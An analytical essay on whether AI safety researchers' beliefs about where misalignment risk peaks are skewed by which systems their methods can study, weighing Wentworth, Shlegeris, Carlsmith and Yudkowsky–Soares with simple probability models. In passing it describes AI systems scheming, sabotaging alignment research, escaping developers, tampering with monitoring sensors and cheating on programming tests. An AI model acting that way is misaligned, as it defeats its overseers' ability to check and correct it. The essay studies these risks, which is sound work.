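# Tractability bias in beliefs about where misalignment risk is concentrated

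## Where the danger may peak, and the charge that researchers follow their methods

Tractability bias is the tendency to think a danger is larger because it is easier to study. Many AI safety researchers think that an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, but they disagree about which systems are most likely to do so. Some expect most of the danger to come from the first AI systems able to change the world greatly, while others expect it to come from the much stronger systems that would follow. People on each side suspect the other side of tractability bias, believing that it places the danger in the systems its own methods work on.

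Researchers call the pursuit of unintended aims misalignment. Transformer's explainer *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the alignment problem as getting an AI system to do what its user wants. Alignment in this sense concerns a system's motives, not its competence or morality. An aligned system might be too stupid to carry out its instructions, or might faithfully help a scammer run a huge phishing campaign. The kind of misalignment that comes up most in this dispute is scheming, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A schemer may behave well in tests for as long as that serves its purpose, so test results are hard to interpret.

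Early transformative AI means the first systems that can greatly change the world, for example by automating scientific research, and whose abilities are roughly human-level. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about where superintelligence begins and how much risk a misaligned one would pose. The peak of risk is the capability level where most of the probability of catastrophe lies.

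Let *p* be the probability that early transformative AI causes a catastrophe, and *q* the probability that superintelligence causes one if the world survives the early stage. The total risk is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, and the early share of it is *p* divided by that total. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10 percent. If *q* is 80 percent, the total is 82 percent and early systems account for only about an eighth of it. If *q* is 5 percent, the total is 14.5 percent and early systems account for more than two thirds. Two people can therefore agree exactly on how dangerous early systems are and still disagree about which stage carries the most risk, because they disagree about what happens afterwards.

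Empirical researchers study misalignment mainly by running experiments on existing models. One might train a language model to misbehave in a known way, then test whether a particular method can detect the misbehaviour. Theorists mainly use argument and mathematics, often to study systems that do not yet exist. A theorist might try to prove whether an idealised agent with a given set of preferences would let its operators switch it off. The boundary between the two groups is not sharp. In the discussion under *PSA*, a forum post about who works on aligning superintelligence, one researcher pointed out that the Alignment Research Center, which does theory, intends to apply its methods to ordinary language models.

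### The case for a late peak

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) that the danger peaks late. He criticised AI control, a research programme that accepts that early systems may be misaligned and looks for safety measures that would prevent disaster even if those systems tried to subvert them. Wentworth thinks this programme addresses a small part of the risk.

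He starts from a two-stage model, which he admits is oversimplified. In the model, superintelligence will very likely kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves certain hard technical problems before building it, and nobody currently knows how. Early transformative AI is far weaker and matters mostly because people hope to use it to solve those problems.

In the typical catastrophe, a company builds an AI that can speed up research, and its alignment team sets the system to work on aligning superintelligence. The system produces what Wentworth calls slop, meaning research that looks fine at first glance and is wrong. The team can't find the error by trying the idea out, as it could in most fields, because that would mean building a superintelligence, and a failed trial could be fatal. The team has also so far worked on near-term systems and has little feel for the later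 problem, so it accepts the wrong solution. The company then builds a much stronger system, and if anybody notices the mistake, it is too late to repair. No AI in this story deceives anyone on purpose.

Wentworth adds other variants that he thinks account for much of the remaining probability. The AI might flatter the team by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. A researcher might ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get back reasoning that sounds good but contains a fatal flaw, since an argument that persuades these particular people is easier to find than a correct one. The company's leaders might never ask for the alignment research, or might implement a dumbed-down version. Somebody might also probe the AI with good tools and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, even though the research is worthless.

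All of this is consistent with early systems being dangerous. Wentworth reports that many researchers put the probability of doom between 2 and 20 percent because they think successful scheming by early AI is about that likely. He calls the range sensible as an estimate of that one event. In the notation above, he accepts their *p* but objects that they have left out *q*.

He also does not think that adding more stages changes the conclusion. In a longer series of systems, the last one before superintelligence has to work out how to align superintelligence, the one before it has to get its successor to do that, and so on back to the humans who start the series. Keeping the earliest system from killing anyone is only one of several requirements.

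Another argument for a late peak is that what developers learn from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make it in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold once it, or a successor, is that powerful. Developers can test safely only in the earlier period. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves, but Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. If he commanded a real army, he would have options he lacked during the trial.

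Yudkowsky and Soares consider two ways around this. Researchers might trick a weak AI into believing that it has a real chance to seize power, but that would only show that their method works on an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick, not on the AI that matters. Or researchers might learn to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how minds change as they grow stronger, which nobody could have tested on the minds in question. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests but would have given the wrong results for a payload sent at relativistic speed. Only small anomalies, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit, hinted at the problem.

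I think the argument's defenders would say it establishes more than a gap, while its critics would not fully accept that it establishes one.

The argument shows that the conditions of testing differ from the conditions of use, but not how often methods that work in the first fail in the second. Newtonian mechanics, for example, worked for planets as well as falling bodies, though it broke down at high speeds. Critics also expect AI systems to gain ability and responsibility gradually, with increasingly large failures to learn from along the way. Defenders answer that these small steps still end at a system that would succeed if it tried to take over, and that no earlier step tested what such a system does.

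One commenter under *PSA* accepts that this position leaves researchers to choose between two bad methods. Theory that nobody can check against experiment has a poor historical record, but experiments on a real superintelligence would kill the experimenters. The commenter prefers theory, while expecting that it probably won't work.

### The case for an early peak

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research and is one of the main proponents of AI control, replied in a comment on Wentworth's post. He called it a reasonable account of control's limitations but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20 percent of all safety research effort. His main claim is that it is robustly good to stop early systems from succeeding at extreme subversion, such as escaping from their developers or sabotaging research on a massive scale. He considers this close to common sense and puts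 some of the burden of proof on anyone who says that scheming by such systems is not a problem.

If a scheming early system secretly sabotages research meant to make superintelligence safe, the resulting deaths may not come until later. Both men still count this as a danger from early AI, so it belongs in *p*. If the AI ruins the research through unintentionally poor work ("slop"), the danger belongs in *q*. Someone who expects the research to go wrong can therefore greatly shift his estimate of where the danger peaks just by changing his mind about whether the failure would be deliberate.

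Shlegeris does not estimate the size of the early danger. He says that doing so would require forecasting the development of powerful AI in detail, including whether escaped AIs might push companies into building uncontrollable superintelligences that they would not otherwise have built. He argues that early scheming is a serious danger that deserves a substantial share of the work, but in this exchange he does not say that it makes up most of the total risk.

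That requires a reason to think that *q* is small once the early stage has gone well. The usual reason is that trustworthy systems of about human ability could solve the later problem themselves. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, develops a cautious version of this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His milestone is an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence on their own, they could build this AI too. Humans may also be able to build only this AI on their own, and need its help to build the superintelligence. Even if they could build either without help, he expects using automated researchers to be faster, since they would work quickly and be easy to copy.

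Carlsmith takes the problem of slop seriously. He separates alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they check mainly by thinking about it. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science and a much weaker one in philosophy or futurism. He hopes to automate the checkable research first and use a great deal of it to improve the tools for judging the rest. He also says this could plausibly fail because nobody can evaluate the work, the AIs scheme, or developers don't allow enough time and money.

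*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, presents a bolder version. The author imagines AI agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers ask these agents to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, then ask that system to build a still more capable one. Each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor, and the labour available for checking grows as the systems improve. To help weaker agents supervise a stronger one, the author suggests having many of them grade it, or giving them answers it lacks, such as the known outcomes of old forecasting questions.

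On this plan, the first agents only have to be reliable at tasks much like the ones they trained on. That is a far lower standard than being safe with unlimited power, which the author says most humans would not be. If the agents can meet the lower standard, the early stage is the decisive one, and a world that gets through it has already done most of what it needs to do.

Critics attack the plan's first step. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before the problem was solved. A commenter under *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* objects that the plan assumes its own conclusion. The commenter argues that current models still cheat on one-hour programming tasks, where automatic checks can catch them, and that no comparable check exists for whether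 a change has made an AI more trustworthy. The author replies that a system trained on one-year research tasks only has to keep following instructions on similar tasks, and sees no reason to be confident that it won't. Much of the dispute about where the danger peaks therefore depends on whether training can make an AI reliable at research that people cannot fully check, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle this.

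The exchange between Wentworth and Shlegeris did not settle the question either. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote in the thread that he expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix, relative to other problems, and that Shlegeris expects the opposite. He said they had found their crux but had not debated it, which was fine because not every debate is worth having. That may be so, but an onlooker will find little in the thread to explain why two well-informed people disagree so sharply.

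### The streetlight and the charge

One proposed explanation comes from an old joke. In *Joke*, a 2013 message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. Around midnight, a policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square, looking for a two-dollar bill. The man lost it on Atlantic Avenue but is searching in the square because the light is better there. In a version O'Toole found in a 1945 joke dictionary, the man is a drunk under a lamppost. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the methodology of social science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), calling it the drunkard's search.

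Scholars now mostly speak of the streetlight effect, which Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, describes as a bias toward searching where it is easier to look. There is some experimental evidence for a similar effect. In a laboratory study, *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* found that revealing the value of one enticing project lowered participants' payoffs and reduced breakthrough discoveries, because people relied on what others had found and produced less new data. That result only concerns which projects people pick, however, and searching under the lamp is not always a mistake. As The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) points out, somebody who doesn't know where he lost his wallet does well to start where the light is, if he is prepared to try the dark alley later.

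The charge against AI safety researchers is that they have looked for misalignment where their methods work for so long that they now believe the risk is concentrated there. That would be a worse mistake than the one made by the man in Copley Square, who searches under the lamp but knows his money is on Atlantic Avenue.

Critics charge that empirical researchers, who make their living by experiment, will find it natural to think that the systems they can experiment on are the dangerous ones. These critics argue that early transformative AI will probably resemble the models researchers can study today, while superintelligence is not available for study at all. Wentworth is the best-known of them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he writes that the large majority of safety researchers are looking for their keys under the streetlight. He mostly takes this claim as given there and goes on to explain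 why researchers choose easy problems.

The same suspicion applies to theorists. Mathematics works best on idealised agents, which pursue clear goals with great competence. A superintelligence seems closer to that ideal than an early system with patchy abilities and muddled motives. People who work by proof and argument may therefore come to see the danger in the systems that suit those methods. Their critics complain that nobody can test claims about such systems. Kaplan also named this tendency the law of the instrument, by which a small boy with a hammer will find that everything he runs into needs pounding. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported listed "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers" among that organisation's faults.

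Neither complaint is new, and a person can hold both. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argues that many alignment researchers do blue-sky theory with little connection to real models, and that most of the rest do vaguely relevant work or build techniques that will predictably fail on superhuman systems.

A belief with a suspicious origin may still be true, and what Wentworth works on does not affect whether his argument about slop is sound. The charge matters because most people cannot evaluate such arguments and go by how many experts agree. Suppose that each researcher has a 60 percent chance of placing the peak early if it is early, and a 40 percent chance if it is late. Each independent opinion in favour of an early peak then multiplies the odds of an early peak by 1.5, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 58. But if all ten hold the view because they work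 with present-day models, and would hold it wherever the danger lay, their agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of ten theorists who agree on a late peak because of their methods. If the charge were wholly true of both groups, a survey of the field would measure only how many people use each method, and would provide no evidence about where the danger is.

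## Separating a belief about risk from a choice of work

Counting researchers' opinions in this way requires knowing what they believe, and their choice of work is poor evidence of their beliefs. Cancer accounts for about 8 percent of the world's ill health and malaria for about 2.7 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Someone who hands out malaria bednets may accept those figures and still think that bednets prevent more illness for the money than another cancer laboratory would. Similarly, a researcher may work on early transformative AI while believing that superintelligence is much more likely to kill everyone.

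### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's entry on this framework, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 while working for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt devised a quantitative version in late 2014. In that version:

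- importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved;
- tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources;
- neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one more person or dollar brings.

Multiplying the three gives the good done by one more person or dollar. Adding an eleventh researcher to a problem increases its resources by 10 percent, while adding one to a problem that already has 1,000 increases them by 0.1 percent.

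People often use "tractability" more loosely. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* describes it as how easy it is to make progress per unit of resources, which combines Cotton-Barratt's tractability with his neglectedness. People who allege tractability bias are using the word in this looser sense.

How hard a problem is to solve should affect whether people work on it, but not how much harm they think it does. Ageing, for example, plays some part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes study how to prevent its causes. 80,000 Hours says this is partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. That is a good reason to work on something else, but a person with tractability bias would also conclude from it that ageing doesn't make many people ill.

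This mistake is easy to make because the criteria are hard to keep separate. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes people counting a single observation three times. They note that a cause is neglected, then call it important because nobody has dealt with it, and tractable because nobody has tried the best approaches. Tractability bias involves similar double counting. The ease of studying a danger is a legitimate reason to work on it, but it also raises people's estimate of how large the danger is.

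If a danger is easy to fix, developers are more likely to fix it in time, so the most obvious inference from tractability is that estimates of the risk should fall. However, a commenter under *Classification of AI alignment research*, a forum post that ranks kinds of safety research by usefulness, thinks that tractability is some evidence of importance, though not necessarily much.

Experiments can also produce evidence that a danger is real, and researchers should then raise their estimates. But they can't know beforehand that this will happen. A researcher who expects next year's experiments to make her more worried already has a reason to be more worried today. Being able to run experiments should therefore not raise anyone's estimate until the results come in.

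### A two-stage model

If *p* and *q* are still the risks of the early and late stages, the probability of surviving both is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Cutting *p* by *d* raises this probability by *d*(1 − *q*), because a world that avoids an early catastrophe still has to get through the later stage. Cutting *q* by *e* raises it by *e*(1 − *p*).

A commenter under *The Case Against AI Control Research* tried this with invented figures, setting *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 99 percent, which makes the chance of survival 0.90 percent. The commenter supposes that an extra billion dollars for AI control would halve *p* and raise survival to 0.95 percent, while the same money spent on aligning superintelligence would cut *q* to 98 percent and raise survival to 1.8 percent. The commenter concludes that both fields deserve billions and that Wentworth's model is not really a case against control. On these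 figures, however, spending the money on aligning superintelligence increases survival by 18 times as much as spending it on control.

That result depends on the commenter's assumption about tractability, which is that a billion dollars improves the log-odds of getting through a stage by the same amount in either field. Here it roughly doubles the odds, from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1 for the early stage and from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 49 for the late stage. Doubling the odds always helps more where survival is less likely, so the assumption guarantees that money does more good at the more dangerous stage.

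Somebody who thinks the risk from superintelligence is much harder to reduce can reach the opposite answer without changing their mind about where most of the risk is. Suppose *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 40 percent. The total risk is then 46 percent, 78 percent of which comes from superintelligence, and the chance of survival is 54 percent. Suppose also that a budget could either halve *p* or reduce *q* by two percentage points. Halving *p* raises the chance of survival to 57 percent, while reducing *q* raises it only to 55.8 percent. Work on superintelligence would have to reduce *q* by about 3.3 points to do as much good.

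The three criteria give the same answer. Removing the late danger would add 36 points to survival and removing the early one would add 6, so the late danger is six times as important. But the budget solves half of the early problem and only a twentieth of the late one, so the early problem is ten times as tractable. A researcher who firmly believes that risk peaks late should therefore still spend this budget on early systems.

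With the same figures, the bias could lead her to choose the less valuable project. Suppose she finds early systems so convenient to study that she comes to put *p* at 20 percent, although the right figure is still 10. She now expects halving *p* to gain 6 points of survival, when it would really gain 3. Somebody then offers her a project that would cut *q* by five points. She turns it down because she expects it to gain only 4 points, but she should take it, since it would really gain 4.5, more than she would gain by halving *p*.

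### How the comparison goes wrong

A researcher's choice to work on early systems doesn't show whether her estimates of the risk were right or inflated. In the thread under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris describes control as a tractable way to make the situation safer and says that it isn't meant to be a complete plan. Another commenter agrees with basically everything in Wentworth's post but still thinks control research has very high expected value, partly because it may be more tractable or produce useful results sooner. Wentworth replies that this doesn't help if the main failure is slop, which control does almost nothing to address. Wentworth and the commenter agree that most of the danger comes from later systems but disagree about what to work on.

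Career choices also depend on what a particular person can do. 80,000 Hours once advised someone choosing between a senior position in international development and a junior one in emerging technology policy. It recommended development because the person could apparently contribute about 100 times as much there. *Classification of AI alignment research* suggests that some people work on weaker AI because it is easier to get paid for, the prerequisites are easier to learn, and the subject seems less fringe.

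Published agendas can mislead in the same way. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents four problems as ready for research. Its section on the wider setting in which AI systems operate concentrates on experimental projects because Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical machine-learning researchers. That was sensible for that audience, but a reader would be wrong to take the list as a ranking of dangers.

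Still, an onlooker can infer something about a person's beliefs from her choice of work. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 99 percent, eliminating the early danger would raise the chance of survival only from 0.9 to 1 percent. A person who works on early systems purely to prevent extinction probably doesn't believe those figures, unless she expects her work to help with superintelligence too.

80,000 Hours considers tractability usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires anticipating the future. When a problem needs new techniques, people rely on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. But in alignment, the people who know a method best have often spent years on it. A commenter under *Classification of AI alignment research* warns that understanding any approach takes so much time that the investment distorts one's view of its value, and that people tend to judge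 other approaches from the standpoint of their own.

A researcher could therefore hold sound views about *p* and *q* and still choose badly because she overrates her method. In the example with *q* at 40 percent, the choice depends on whether the late project would cut *q* by 2 points or by more than 3.3. Nobody can currently measure that difference. The comparison can also depend on how people describe the problems. 80,000 Hours notes that well-chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. "Detecting sabotage by AI research assistants" will look more solvable than "aligning superintelligence" partly because it names a smaller task.

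Progress on the later danger may also be harder to see. *Against neglectedness* argues that reasoning from neglectedness does not apply to causes where progress does little good until all the pieces are combined at the end. A theory of how to align superintelligence might be like that. If *q* is 40 percent, a project with a 5 percent chance of completely removing the late danger cuts *q* by two percentage points on average, but it has a 95 percent chance of removing none of the danger. An experimenter who improves a detection method can watch her scores rise, but halving a model's failure rate on a test may reduce *p* by much less than half.

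The model's most serious simplification is its assumption that work on one stage leaves the other unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to expect early work to affect the later stage, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. An unsafe choice is hard to undo once designers have built around it.

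Wentworth doubts that most alignment work on current models will carry over even to moderately different systems. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* he imagines developers greatly scaling up models that reason in written text. The text might resemble the records of a whole society and be far too long for people to read. The system's actions might also have little to do with what its parts wrote, just as a charity can constantly discuss poverty without reducing it. Shlegeris is more hopeful and thinks control techniques probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models.

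A small carry-over can reverse the earlier results. With *q* at 99 percent, halving *p* alone looked almost pointless, but if the same work also cut *q* by one point, survival would reach 1.9 percent, slightly more than with the late project. People who expect superintelligence to be nearly always fatal should therefore judge early research almost entirely by whether it carries over.

The effect could also be harmful. One commenter in the thread worries that preventing small disasters would keep people from becoming alarmed until an AI arrives that control can't stop. Another objects that methods for getting useful research out of AI would also speed up the building of superintelligence. With *q* at 40 percent, a side effect that raised *q* by 3.2 percentage points would cancel the benefit of halving *p*.

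### Whether the right problem matters more than progress

Some people reject this weighing of importance against tractability, at least in practice. The commenter who called tractability weak evidence of importance also tells researchers not to choose problems because they are easy to study. The commenter argues that one unit of progress in the best direction is worth more than 1,000 units in a random useful direction because the world is high-dimensional, apparently meaning that research can go in so many independent directions that a random one barely overlaps with the right one. In a space of a million dimensions, for instance, two random directions typically overlap by about one part in a thousand. However, the commenter does not explain why research would have anywhere near that many dimensions, and researchers do not choose their directions at random.

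80,000 Hours argues that problems differ enormously in importance and neglectedness, and that differences in tractability don't seem to offset this, so switching problems might multiply a person's impact by more than 100. It also says that people are often tempted by an issue they consider second-tier because it seems easier to enter. But it compares problems as different as global poverty and human extinction, and two stages of AI development may differ much less.

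Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied under *Classification of AI alignment research* that tractability and neglectedness matter too. He thinks even a perfectly altruistic person who cares only about reducing extinction risk can legitimately choose some research because it is easier. He agrees that choosing the right problem is important, and adds that research can do good without solving anything, for example by convincing people that a problem exists or by bringing them into the field. But he says it still isn't great to build a field that then solves the wrong problem.

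How much the choice of problem matters depends on *q*. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 99 percent, removing the late danger entirely would raise the chance of survival by 89.1 percentage points and removing the early one would raise it by 0.1, a ratio of nearly 900 to 1. Hardly any difference in ease could make up for that. If *q* is 40 percent, the ratio is 6 to 1, and the early danger becomes the better one to work on if it is ten times easier to reduce. The advice to put the right problem first is therefore close to correct for somebody who already believes that superintelligence is almost certain to be fatal, but it should not persuade somebody who doesn't believe that.

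### What would count as evidence of bias

To detect tractability bias in someone's beliefs, one would need her separate estimates of *p* and *q*, preferably given before anyone asks what she would fund. Her beliefs show the bias if those estimates change with how easy the danger is to study while the evidence about the danger stays the same.

Suppose a laboratory releases a tool that makes it much easier to test current models for hidden aims. Researchers would be biased if they raised their estimates of *p* when they got the tool, before it had found anything, but they would be learning if they raised them because it found hidden aims in most models. The equivalent for theorists might be a theorem that makes idealised agents easier to analyse, which should not raise anybody's estimate of *q* unless it also gives them reason to think that real systems will resemble those agents or be more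 dangerous than they had supposed.

People's stated reasons can also reveal the bias, as when someone argues that superintelligence is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is impossible to experiment on. That impossibility is a reason to work on something else, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

Another sign of this bias would be a total risk estimate that leaves out one of the stages. Wentworth suggests in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that the common estimates of 2 to 20 percent do this. Suppose a researcher puts both *p* and the total risk at 10 percent, which implies that *q* is zero. If, when asked, she puts *q* at 40 percent, her total should have been 46 percent, and she has left out the danger that her experiments cannot reach. If she puts *q* at 1 percent and can explain why, her total was nearly right and there is no sign of bias. Wentworth does not show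 which answer the researchers who make these estimates would give.

A difference between empirical researchers' and theorists' estimates of *p* would be weaker evidence of tractability bias. Empirical researchers might give higher estimates because their methods have biased them, or because people who already feared early systems chose to do experiments. If the two groups' average estimates differed, at least one average would have to be wrong, but the difference alone would not show that ease of study caused the error.

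## Examining the charge against empirical researchers

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) is the fullest version of the charge against empirical researchers. He offers no evidence that anyone's estimate of *p* or *q* depends on how easy a danger is to study. He takes it as a premise that the field looks where it is easiest to look, because answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. He links to a series of his own posts and to one by Nate Soares for the underlying case. He admits that the researchers he describes would call him unfair, and apologises to them.

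Most of the post's explanations for streetlighting concern why people work on a problem, and only some concern what they believe about the danger.

### Selection by visible results

Wentworth's main explanation is a story about two recent computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a training programme or win a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any likely bottleneck, but this is very hard to measure,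 and Bob has results that anybody can see.

If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easy problems, although nobody has changed their mind. Alice may still think that superintelligence is the main danger. The story is about what people choose to work on, and Wentworth himself says that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

Several people who commented on the post recognised the pattern. One thinks almost all junior researchers have an incentive to keep grinding out papers for longer than they should. This commenter would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress. Another had repeatedly spent months on the hard version of the problem, alone and unfunded, and burned out each time. A third had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work.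 People who agree with a complaint are more likely to reply with stories like these, but one of Wentworth's sharpest critics also says publication incentives distort a lot of research and papers often exaggerate how valid their assumptions are.

The story doesn't establish that Alice was right to give up or that Bob's work leads nowhere. One researcher called these conclusions massively overconfident, since no theoretical result rules out either approach and people sometimes abandon a method at the first apparent hurdle. Funders who reward visible results will keep Bob whether or not his results are valuable, and they will lose some people they should have kept. Another commenter pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. A funder who wanted papers every six months would have dropped them both, along with many people who were simply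 stuck.

### Turning away from a problem that offers no starting point

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. In extreme cases, nobody could detect a failure, so nobody could learn from it or train the AI to avoid it. She wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier.

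Carol then finds a justification. She might add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it, or say that the easier version will make useful progress at the margin. She might say that her work is only meant for near-term AI, which will hopefully solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because her friends treat her work as useful.

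This explanation does apply to beliefs. If Carol's dislike of thinking about superintelligence leads her to decide that near-term AI will take care of it, she has lowered her estimate of *q* for a bad reason. A commenter describes how such a mistake could spread to other beliefs. Someone attached to the idea of keeping AI in a sealed computer may come to doubt that AI could ever be capable enough to escape. They will then also see little wrong with a plan to release AI in stages and recall it if it misbehaves, since they no longer expect it to be able to resist.

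How often this happens is unclear. Wentworth says that a workshop in which people planned solutions to levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game, apparently reproduced the first of Carol's justifications very reliably, but he gives no figures. One commenter asked whether people really flinch like this, since they can win credit for pointing out a new difficulty. Another answered that they absolutely do, and that five years earlier people had admitted more or less openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. But people who admit this have compromised on their work without deceiving themselves about where they think the real problems are.

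Wentworth adds that the details of Carol's justification hardly matter, because if someone argues her out of one she will quickly find another. That makes his explanation hard to test, since he could dismiss any defence she gave as another excuse. It also treats good and bad reasons alike. He counts Carol's hope that early AI will help align its successors as an excuse, but Carlsmith makes the same argument.

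A commenter who shares Wentworth's worries about superintelligence disputes the claim that argument is useless. In this person's experience, empirical researchers are often willing to discuss how their work might be ineffective, and even to change direction. The commenter complains that the critics mostly repeat one general objection, often seemingly without having read the papers.

### The defence of simplified problems

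Another critic replied that Carol's first two justifications describe standard ways to solve problems. Adding an assumption is part of what the mathematician George Pólya called understanding the problem, and solving an easier version often helps people solve the full one. The critic said this approach has a great record in complicated engineering, as long as somebody eventually solves the hard version.

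The critic also thinks many "core hard problems" are not yet problems anybody can work on. For example, Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knows what is going on inside AI's giant matrices of numbers describes people's ignorance but doesn't give researchers a task. Editing a model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data is a task, because a researcher can tell whether she has done it. On this view, people make progress on the big worries by turning them into tasks like this and checking that the tasks are still relevant.

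Whether a simplification helps depends on whether researchers can later remove it. If Carol tests her method on a small model, she can try it on larger ones and see how quickly it gets worse. Suppose instead that her method compares the AI's reports with sensor readings, and she assumes the readings are accurate. If the sensors are tampered with, the method has nothing reliable to compare the reports with, so she may have learned very little about the original problem, however well the method scores. Both projects simplify a hard problem, so Wentworth's critics are right that simplifying is no sign of evasion, but they would still have to defend each simplification separately.

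The same critic points out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. The lists that Wentworth links to all differ, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, once wrote out 27 disagreements with one of Yudkowsky's. Most people's views about the core of the problem must therefore be wrong, and someone who refuses to leave the wrong problem can waste years on it. The critic guesses that such stubbornness has set the field back as much as streetlighting has. However, Wentworth's argument requires less agreement than this suggests, because people can know that the tractable problems are not the hard ones without knowing which problems are.

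### A comparison with scaling

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment under *The Field of AI Alignment* that most work on aligning current models is basically streetlighting, but denied that this made the whole field misdirected. He compared it with research on making AI more capable. Older specialists in language and vision used to say that neural networks only matched surface patterns, so building bigger ones was no progress toward real understanding. Gao thinks this view was reasonable at the time, since the networks often failed at basic reasoning, but it became steadily harder to defend as work that hadn't seemed to address the hard problem turned out to be progress on it. He adds that the field advanced alarmingly fast even though at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were useless for building general AI.

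Wentworth replied that he could accept 90 percent of the work being bad, but that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in capabilities research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale.

Gao's comparison shows that a field can contain vital work even when most of its work is poor and its fashions are misguided. He concedes that this doesn't prove alignment contains such work. The two cases also differ in an important way, because people who built larger networks could measure whether they worked better, and those measurements eventually proved the sceptics wrong. Nobody can yet measure whether a method would align a superintelligence, so a mistaken approach could remain popular for much longer.

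Wentworth judges a result by whether it will still be useful once people have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed unpredictably. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, does fairly well by this test. He told Gao that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as the world seems to have. Much of that work is experimental, so he isn't objecting to experiments as such.

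Gao then listed four other promising kinds of work, including building deliberately misaligned models and finding ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than humans, though he made an exception for one mathematical theory of how networks learn. Other commenters asked him to explain. The two disagree about the research itself, and stories about how funders treat Bob or why Carol changed topics can't settle that.

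### Who enters the field

Wentworth calls recruitment the main problem. As he understands it, most newcomers in recent years have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He describes them as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who lack the skill to find a starting point on the hard problems. He thinks that takes roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, mainly because physicists know so much applied mathematics that they can borrow tools from other problems.

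A commenter writing from the perspective of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, said this seemed quite wrong. Undergraduates made up only about 20 percent of participants in its last four or so rounds, and about half the people it accepts are working professionals. In the latest round, student groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. MATS is only one programme, and some of its applicants may have joined a student club years earlier, but Wentworth gives no figures of his own.

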